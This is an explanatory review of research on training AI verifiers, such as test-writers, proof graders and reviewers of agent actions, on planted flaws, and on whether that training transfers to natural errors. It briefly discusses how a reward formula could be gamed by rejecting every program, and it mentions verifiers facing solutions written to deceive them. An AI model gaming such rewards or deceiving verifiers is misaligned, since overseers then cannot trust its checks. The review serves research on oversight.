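A developer can confirm every planted flaw in a training set and still not know whether the verifier will catch flaws that nobody planted. Training transfers when practice on errors from one source makes a verifier better at judging errors from another. To test whether training on planted flaws transfers, the developer needs natural errors, which are errors a person or model made while trying to do the work properly.

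Testing a verifier on new planted flaws can't show whether it finds natural ones, because the new flaws may carry the same style cues as those in the training data. OpenAI's raters, for example, favoured CriticGPT's critiques less strongly on natural bugs than on inserted ones.

The developer also has to test the same model before training, since it may already catch many natural flaws, and both tests have to include sound work. Suppose training raises the share of flawed bus reports that a verifier flags from 50% to 80%. If the share of sound reports it flags also rises, from 10% to 40%, the gap is still 40 points, and the verifier is flagging more reports without getting better at telling flawed ones from sound ones.

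### Training a model to write tests that reject wrong repairs

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, measured how well training on altered programs carried over to natural mistakes. They trained Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on problems from SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, the model writes a repair and a test that acts as its verifier. The test contains assertions, or statements about what the program should do, and rejects a repair if any of them fails.

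The model first learned by imitating 5,061 records of repair attempts. Reinforcement learning then rewarded its tests for rejecting wrong programs from three sources:

- A program changed the model's repair by fixed rules, for example by shifting a boundary or replacing a value.
- Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote part of the repair so that it was subtly wrong.
- The model's other attempts at the same problem supplied natural mistakes.

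The benchmark's own tests, which the model never saw, checked every candidate, and the researchers counted only those that failed as wrong. If a test rejects k of n wrong programs, it earns

k/n + b + h

The bonus b is 0.5 if the test rejects all n programs and 0 otherwise. The term h is −0.5 if the test accepts the model's own repair when that repair is wrong, −0.25 if it rejects the repair when the repair is correct, and 0 otherwise. With eight wrong programs, a test that judges the repair correctly scores 0.75 if it rejects six of them and 1.5 if it rejects all eight.

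The penalty for rejecting correct work is small. By this formula alone, a test that rejects every program would score 1.25 when the repair is correct. The model doesn't seem to have exploited this, because its tests accepted more correct repairs as training went on.

### From altered programs to natural mistakes

The researchers then compared the model's tests at three stages of training, using wrong repairs for problems it had not trained on. The table shows the percentage of wrong repairs the tests rejected at each stage, and its last column shows the percentage of correct alternative repairs that the fully trained model's tests accepted.

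| Source of the wrong repairs | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement | Correct repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules used in training | 72 | 80 | 91 | 80 |
| Rules kept out of training | 64 | 73 | 84 | 78 |
| A model kept out of training | 58 | 68 | 79 | 76 |
| Other systems' failed repairs | 51 | 62 | 74 | 78 |

The first three sources are edits, because each starts from a finished repair and changes part of it. The last is the closest to writing a whole artifact, because another system read the problem, chose an approach and wrote the entire repair, so a misunderstanding could have shaped all of it. But that system had no hidden instruction, and a whole repair can be tiny. After imitation training, the model's own repairs typically changed two lines in one file.

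The natural mistakes were probably harder to catch in the first place, which may explain why the trained model's rejection rate fell from 91% to 74% across the four sources. The untrained model had practised on none of these errors, yet its rate also fell, from 72% to 51% (first column). Mohsin and colleagues instead attribute the trained model's fall to the growing distance from the training errors.

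Reinforcement learning added 11 points with each kind of edit and 12 with natural mistakes, so the gain hardly depended on the source. Acceptance of correct repairs also rose, from 60% to 78% in one set of results and from 72% to 80% in another. The tests therefore got better at separating wrong repairs from correct ones, and did not just become stricter.

When the researchers used the trained model's tests to choose among the untrained model's repairs, the share of problems solved also rose, from 31.9% to 36.5%. None of the flaws in the wrong repairs were planted. Still, only 41.7% of the repairs that the trained model's tests accepted were correct, up from 26.8% before reinforcement learning.

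### How much of the gain came from planted errors

The training also included the model's own failed attempts, so these results don't show what planted errors would achieve alone. Some of the gain also came from reinforcement learning in general. On a separate collection of wrong repairs, the rejection rate rose from 73% to 78% when the researchers rewarded only correct repairs, and to 87.4% with the full reward, so about a third of the improvement didn't require rewarding the model for catching wrong programs.

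Mohsin and colleagues also describe that collection as natural mistakes. They do not clearly explain why the tests rejected 87.4% of them but only 74% of the natural mistakes in the table, so the lower figure is safer to rely on.

Other comparisons suggest that the planted errors contributed and that their quality mattered. When training used only rule-based changes, 35.0% of the repairs that the tests accepted were correct. Adding errors planted by a model the same size as the one in training raised this to 37.5%, and using Claude's errors raised it to 41.7%. Errors that take more understanding to plant may teach the verifier more.

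Including correct work in training also helped. In one variant, each assertion lost credit for rejecting a correct alternative repair. Acceptance of correct repairs rose from 78% to 84%, and rejection of natural mistakes rose from 74% to 78%. A developer may therefore be able to catch more flaws while raising fewer false alarms.

These results apply to runnable software. The model learned to write an executable test, which wouldn't help it find the slant in a report, and it never had to explain what was wrong. Repairs also counted as wrong if they failed the benchmark's tests, many of which OpenAI's audit had found to be faulty. On SWE-bench Pro, a different set of problems, the share of accepted repairs that were correct rose only from 21.0% to 24.7%.

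### Models that missed their own mistakes

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, had much less success. They wanted to teach models to notice and correct mistakes while solving a problem, without using reinforcement learning. They used three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku.

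The researchers trained two copies of each model. One learned only from correct worked solutions. For the other, one solution in five contained one to four planted errors. For example, before the correct step in a multiplication, 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252, they might insert a version with a wrong carry, which gives 106,252, followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake". The model learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

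The planted errors closely resembled real ones. The researchers had studied the mistakes models made in multiplication and written rules to reproduce them. To test the rules, they collected 100 natural mistakes from each model and drew 10,000 planted errors for each mistake. Between 95% and 99% of the natural mistakes appeared among the planted errors, exactly as the model had written them.

Training on planted errors improved accuracy in multiplication by less than 5%. In Sudoku it brought gains of about 10% for two of the models and none for the third. The researchers had hoped for much larger improvements.

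They then gave the models unfinished solutions that ended in an error and checked whether the models noticed the error. The natural errors came from the copies that had trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Detecting an error often did not lead to correcting it. In multiplication, Qwen corrected 99% of the planted errors but only 40% of the natural ones. Sometimes it flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

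### Why covering the errors was not enough

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to a difference in where the errors occur. Their program could put a carry error in any sum, while a model makes carry errors in certain sums that mislead it. A model trained on the planted errors may learn to spot an out-of-place digit but still get those sums wrong. When it checks such a step, it can repeat the reasoning that produced the error and get the same answer.

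They also considered whether checking was too hard, since checking a multiplication step takes about as much work as doing it. So they added Sudoku, where a move is much easier to check than to find. The gains were larger on Sudoku for two models, but recognition of natural errors still collapsed.

The high coverage figures are less surprising than they look, because an error with a 0.03% chance per draw has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 draws. In multiplication, where Qwen's recognition held up best, its natural mistakes were often common among the planted errors. The researchers measured coverage only for multiplication, so a poor match between planted and natural errors could explain some of the collapse in Sudoku.

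Self-correction is also harder than judging someone else's work. The model has to stop partway, reject a step it has just accepted, and produce a better one. A verifier's task is to look for errors, and it can reject a report without being able to write a correct version. It can also be a different model from the writer, with different weaknesses.

The contrast with the coding results has other possible causes. Mohsin and colleagues trained a far larger model with reinforcement learning and included the model's own failed repairs in its training. According to Wu and colleagues, planted errors don't reproduce this kind of error. Neither study shows which of these differences mattered.

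Wu and colleagues also tried asking language models to plant more realistic errors. In early experiments, the errors were often implausible or disclosed in the text itself. The researchers think that careful examples in the prompt might help, and that asking language models may be the only way to produce large numbers of errors in more complicated reasoning.

### Planted errors in mathematical proofs

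A small, self-published experiment with proofs gives a more hopeful result, though only for one model. GPT-4.1 edited subtle mistakes into proofs from a public collection, and OpenAI's o4-mini was trained by reinforcement learning to rate how likely a proof was to be correct. The test used solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad that other models had written and human experts had graded, so the errors were natural. The training included no problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest such competition.

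After training, o4-mini's total marks differed from the experts' by an average of 5.91 points out of 42, which was 46% less than before. Three open models trained on similar data hardly improved. This may be because a strong model is already able to check a proof and needs only a little training to do so consistently, but the open models were also trained with different methods and settings. The competition has only six problems, and o4-mini was generally worse at marking solutions by stronger models, whose mistakes were probably less obvious.

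### Longer plans and false alarms

A verifier may also have to judge work that is longer than its training examples. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, studied models that review an AI agent's planned actions, such as refunds and orders, before the agent carries them out. They edited sound plans by replacing the final action with a wrong one, so each flawed plan had a clean original for comparison. The models saw the last one, two, three, five or eight actions of each plan.

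Llama 3.3 70B, with no special training, caught 76.5% of the planted errors in a shop's customer service when it reviewed one action and 97.0% when it reviewed eight. But it also rejected more sound plans, with the rate rising from 41.9% to 93.5%. Measuring only the planted errors would have made longer reviews look more effective.

A 14B model trained on plans of one or two actions, half of them sound and half flawed, still rejected 93.5% of sound plans when it reviewed eight actions. It rejected flawed plans at a rate only 4 percentage points higher. Training on plans of every length could fix the problem for the lengths included in training.

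This may not apply fully to a finished report. In a longer review, the model often rejected plans because it couldn't see the results of actions the agent had not yet carried out. When the researchers supplied those results, Llama's rejection rate for sound eight-action plans fell from 93.5% to 29.0%. A verifier reading a long report has the whole text, although it may lack the data behind it.

Han and colleagues also collected wrong actions that a model had proposed on its own. Untrained reviewers caught more of these errors when they saw three actions than when they saw one, by 9.7 percentage points among 31 errors (95% interval −3.2 to 25.8) and 7.1 points among 99 (−1.0 to 15.2). Both intervals include zero. The results of this small test are consistent with the increase seen for planted errors, but because the reviewers were untrained, the test doesn't show whether training on planted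 errors helps reviewers catch real ones.

### FindTheFlaws: solutions with errors that experts have described

Recchia and colleagues collected solutions and arguments in five datasets and had specialists check them. They used the material to test existing models, not to train a verifier. Its flaws arose in different ways:

| Dataset | How the flaws arose |
|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics and science) | GPT-4 changed a step in an expert's solution |
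| Python650 (programming) | GPT-4 planted a bug in a program written by a person |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | GPT-4 drafted a whole explanation for a wrong answer, and experts usually revised it |
| CELS (law, surgery and the invented language Lojban) | Models argued for both answers to each question |
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | GPT-4 answered difficult questions and often got them wrong |

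The first two datasets contain flaws planted by editing. GPQA Diamond Plus is close to hidden instruction, because the model wrote the whole explanation to mislead. In CELS, half the arguments support the wrong answer, but nobody told the models which error to make. Only the medical answers contain purely natural mistakes.

Those natural mistakes were slow to check and hard to agree on. Clinicians, who could look things up, spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the answer in the official key. Recchia and colleagues left these questions out of their main results because they couldn't tell whether the clinicians or the key were wrong.

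A transfer test should ask for a critique as well as a verdict, because verdicts alone can miss differences between models. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at judging whether an explanation was sound, but clearly worse at identifying the error.

Recchia and colleagues warn that the flaws in their datasets may differ from those a model trying to deceive would produce. The best models they tested in early 2025 already matched or beat individual experts on most of the datasets, so the material may no longer be difficult enough for a current verifier.

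### No matched comparison of edits and whole artifacts

Almost all the evidence that verifiers trained on planted flaws can find real ones comes from flaws planted by editing. The planted errors in the coding, arithmetic, proof and agent experiments all changed part of an existing piece of work. The only whole artifacts in that training were the coding model's own failed repairs, which nobody had planted. Kirchner and colleagues trained a verifier on whole solutions written to deceive it, but they tested its robustness with new attackers that were also trying to deceive it.

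None of these studies trains two otherwise identical verifiers, one on artifacts with flaws edited in and one on whole artifacts written under hidden instructions, and tests both on natural flaws. *BugPilot* comes closest, but its models learned to fix bugs rather than find them. It is therefore still unknown whether hidden instructions produce better training data for a verifier than edits do.

A fair comparison of a verifier trained on flaws planted by hidden instruction with one trained on edited flaws would use the same tasks, generator and number of confirmed flaws for both. Both would also need flawless examples of similar quality, which is difficult because only editing starts from a clean original. The test set should separate local flaws from non-local ones. A verifier trained on whole artifacts could be better at detecting non-local flaws, such as missing pupils, and worse at detecting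 local ones, such as a wrong figure, and a single average would hide both results.

The test set would also have to be large. Suppose one verifier catches 74% of natural flaws and the other 79%. On the 160 flawed medical answers that Recchia and colleagues kept for their main results, that 5-point difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 9 points if the verifiers' mistakes were independent. The developer would need about 1,100 flaws for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking them at 29 minutes each would take one clinician more than 500 hours.
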